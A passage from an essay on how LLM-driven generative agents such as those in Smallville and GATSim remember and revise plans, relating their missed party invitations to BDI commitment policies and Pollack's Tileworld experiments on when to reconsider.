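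The engineers picked the model's top choice 47 percent of the time for reflections, 40 percent for actions, 31 percent for plans and 29 percent for importance ratings. Picking at random would have matched it about a third of the time. Gao and colleagues suggest that badly rated memories could push useful ones out of the prompt and lead agents to forget arrangements. Only one person judged each decision, so the figures don't show how often two people would have agreed.

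Smallville's rating prompt gives another reason to take this idea seriously. It has the model rate the "poignancy" of a memory, from 1 for brushing teeth to 10 for a break-up or a college acceptance. A promise to be at a cafe at 5:00 is hardly poignant, but the model needs it when it drafts the next day's plan. Asking a crush out on a date, by contrast, scores 8. Maria, who had a crush on Klaus, invited him to the party on the night of the 13th, and both came. Two guests are too few to prove the explanation, but if it is right, agents should miss dull appointments more often than romantic ones, which researchers could check over many runs.

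The three agents with conflicts may be the more interesting group, because keeping to a project despite a competing invitation is a form of persistence. Park and colleagues could have checked Rajiv's reason for staying away, his upcoming show, against his plan for the 14th. They verified agents' claims to know about the party by finding the conversation in which each had heard of it, but they report no similar check on the reasons for staying away.

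A simple experiment would separate some of these explanations. Researchers could rerun the midnight planning prompt for the four interested agents and add one line to the previous day's summary, saying that Isabella had invited the agent to a party at 5 pm the next day. If most of the new plans included the party, the model does plan to attend when the prompt mentions the invitation, and the scaffold had lost that information. If the plans still left the party out, the agents had probably expressed interest only out of politeness.

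A memory also fades little in one night. In Smallville, its recency score before rescaling falls to 0.89 after a day without retrieval, 0.43 after a week and 0.03 after a month. GATSim uses a similar rate of decay and also gives each memory an expiry date based on its importance. A composer who put a piece aside for a month would need another reason to think of it again, such as a relevant situation or a high importance rating.

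### Blind, single-minded and open-minded

Designers of artificial agents were working on when to abandon a plan long before language models existed. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) illustrates the problem with the example of a system that schedules landings at an airport. The wind may change while the system is still calculating, or after it has given the pilots their instructions. Under classical decision theory, the system would recalculate after every change, which takes time it could use to direct aircraft. An ordinary program would carry out its first answer to the end, even if the wind had made that answer useless.

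Their solution is to give an agent commitments that last until a stated condition ends them. In an earlier paper, *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), they defined three policies, which differ only in that condition. In simplified form:

```
blind:          I(φ)  until  B(φ)
single-minded:  I(φ)  until  B(φ)  or  ¬B(◊φ)
open-minded:    I(φ)  until  B(φ)  or  ¬G(◊φ)
```

As before, φ is a state of affairs such as "the piece is finished". I(φ) means the agent intends φ, B stands for its beliefs and G for its goals. ◊φ means φ can still come about.

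A blindly committed Eddy keeps composing until he believes the piece is finished, even if he can't finish it. A single-minded Eddy also stops when he no longer believes he can finish it. An open-minded Eddy stops when finishing it is no longer his goal. He also gives up on a piece he no longer believes he can finish, because Rao and Georgeff assume that agents only have goals they believe are possible.

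Rao and Georgeff add a rule against procrastination, under which an agent eventually drops every intention. A blind agent can drop an intention only by coming to believe it has achieved it, so under this rule it will eventually believe it has succeeded. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that this result is flawed, because the proof holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions.

More usefully, they prove that a single-minded agent will come to believe it has reached its goal if it does only what it intends to do and if, after each action, it still holds the belief it formed beforehand that the goal would remain within reach. An agent that forgets this belief may give up too soon. Eddy is at risk of this because what he believes at 3:00 about his piece depends on which memories the scaffold retrieves.

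Smallville's day plan matches none of the three policies. The table covers the case where the piece is unfinished at 1:00 and Eddy notices each change.

| What happens | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded | Smallville's day plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eddy finishes the piece at 3:00 | Stops | Stops | Stops | Continues until 5:00, unless the model reacts |
| Every instrument breaks for good, and the piece can't be finished | Continues | Stops | Stops | Continues until 5:00, unless the model reacts |
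| He loses interest in the piece | Continues | Continues | Stops | Continues until 5:00, unless the model reacts |
| It is 5:00 and the piece is unfinished | Continues | Continues | Continues | Stops |

If the model never reacts, the day plan is more rigid than blind commitment until 5:00, because it continues even after the agent has succeeded. After 5:00, it is a weaker commitment than any of the three policies. The reaction check can correct the rigidity during the afternoon, but nothing in the loop corrects the weakness after 5:00.

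Rao and Georgeff also describe a mixed agent that is open-minded about its ends, so it can change its goals, and single-minded about the means, so it does not reconsider a method once it has committed to it. Smallville comes fairly close to this mixture. The day plan fixes the means, four hours of composing at a set time, while the scaffold keeps rewriting the description that contains the end. Persistence with a project needs the opposite mixture, in which Eddy keeps working on the same piece but can change the keyboard, the room or the hour.

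### Tiles and holes

Experiments can help determine how readily an agent should reconsider its plans. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated world for such experiments and described it in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). They expected the best policy for reconsidering plans to depend on the agent's surroundings. In the Tileworld, an agent moves around a grid, avoids obstacles and brings tiles to holes. Objects appear and disappear at a rate the researcher sets, so a hole may vanish when the agent is halfway there.

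Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld to compare bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious ones, which reconsider at every opportunity. Their results showed that commitment can make an agent more effective. Pollack, in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, tested whether this held in a richer Tileworld. The agent had to refuel, could stockpile tiles, and scored more points for filling a hole with tiles of the matching shape, so it had more to deliberate about.

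Pollack varied the agent's commitment over 14 levels and the world's rate of change over 11. She ran 51 trials for each of the 154 combinations, 7,854 in all. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time the agent takes to move one square. She measured the outcome as a normalised score.

More committed agents generally scored higher, though beyond a certain point more commitment made no difference. The gap between the boldest and the most cautious agent was not very large, but it was statistically significant at nine of the eleven speeds, with the strongest evidence at speed 20 (t = 7.00). It was not significant at speed 1, the slowest (t = 1.12), because scores varied widely and both agents could sometimes complete every task. It was also not significant at speed 60 (t = 0.71), because both agents failed at nearly everything.

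In Pollack's experiment, the advantage of boldness first grew as the world sped up, then shrank in the fastest worlds. It never turned into a disadvantage, even though plans go out of date soonest in those worlds. She explains the rise and fall by two effects. As the world speeds up, an agent loses more by spending time thinking, which favours the bold agent. But it also loses more by missing opportunities, and a bold agent misses more of them.

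The first of these problems, time lost to thinking, hardly arises in Smallville. In the Tileworld, holes vanish while the agent thinks, but Smallville advances one step at a time and apparently waits for the model, which is why two game days took several real ones. If the program reconsidered Eddy's plan every five minutes, the researchers would pay for more calls to the model, but Eddy would lose no time at the keyboard. So Pollack's result isn't a direct argument for keeping Eddy to his plan.

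Reconsidering has a different cost for Eddy, because every time the program reopens his plan, the model may send him away for no good reason. Suppose this happens in 1 of 100 checks and costs him 100 minutes of composing each time. Each check then costs him 1 minute on average. Suppose also that something that really calls for a new plan, such as a broken keyboard, happens every 200 minutes on average, and that he wastes his time from then until the next check. With c for the cost of a check, m for the average time between such events and T for the time between checks, the share of his time that he loses is roughly

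loss = c / T + T / (2m)

The loss is smallest when T is the square root of 2cm, which is 20 minutes here. Eddy then loses about 10 percent of his time, compared with 21 percent if the program checks every 5 minutes or every 80. With a steadier model that sends him away needlessly in only 1 of 1,000 checks, the best interval drops to about 6 minutes and the loss to about 3 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that the best setting of the loop depends on the model. Leaving plans closed works better with an easily distracted model, but a steady model can reopen them often and so adapt sooner.

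### When a language model should replan

Smallville runs its reaction check when something happens near an agent rather than at fixed intervals. The program therefore prompts the model as soon as Eddy sees a broken keyboard, but also every time a neighbour passes. It won't prompt the model about a change Eddy can't see, such as a moved deadline, unless someone tells him.

Liu and colleagues let agents in GATSim revise their plans only at certain moments, to balance responsiveness against efficiency. They argue that constant revision would be expensive and unrealistic, and each agent already used about a million tokens per simulated day. Most of the moments they chose are natural pauses, when a change of plan interrupts little. For a composer, the end of a section might be such a pause, if the system tracked sections. Liu and colleagues also recommend checking a plan several times after the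 model writes it, and using ordinary code to enforce rules that a plan must not break. For example, an agent who drives to work can't leave the car there and drive home. Such code could also reject a rewritten plan that dropped an unfinished project without giving a reason.

A designer can also improve the model's answers without changing when it is called. Gao and colleagues trained three small open models on outputs their engineers preferred, then tested the models in ten new events, with three runs of three simulated days each. Two other language models judged the results. The trained models did better on all five measures, with especially large gains in acting at the right time, respecting the constraints of the event, and fulfilling the agent's role and goal. Imitating the preferred outputs was enough to produce most of the improvement.

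The agents' program was the same before and after training, so these gains came from the model. They suggest that a better model could have brought more guests to Isabella's party on time. But Gao and colleagues gave every agent an explicit goal for the event and included it in the context for each decision, so their agents never had to remember the party. In Smallville, some of the seven who stayed away may have done so because they didn't remember it.
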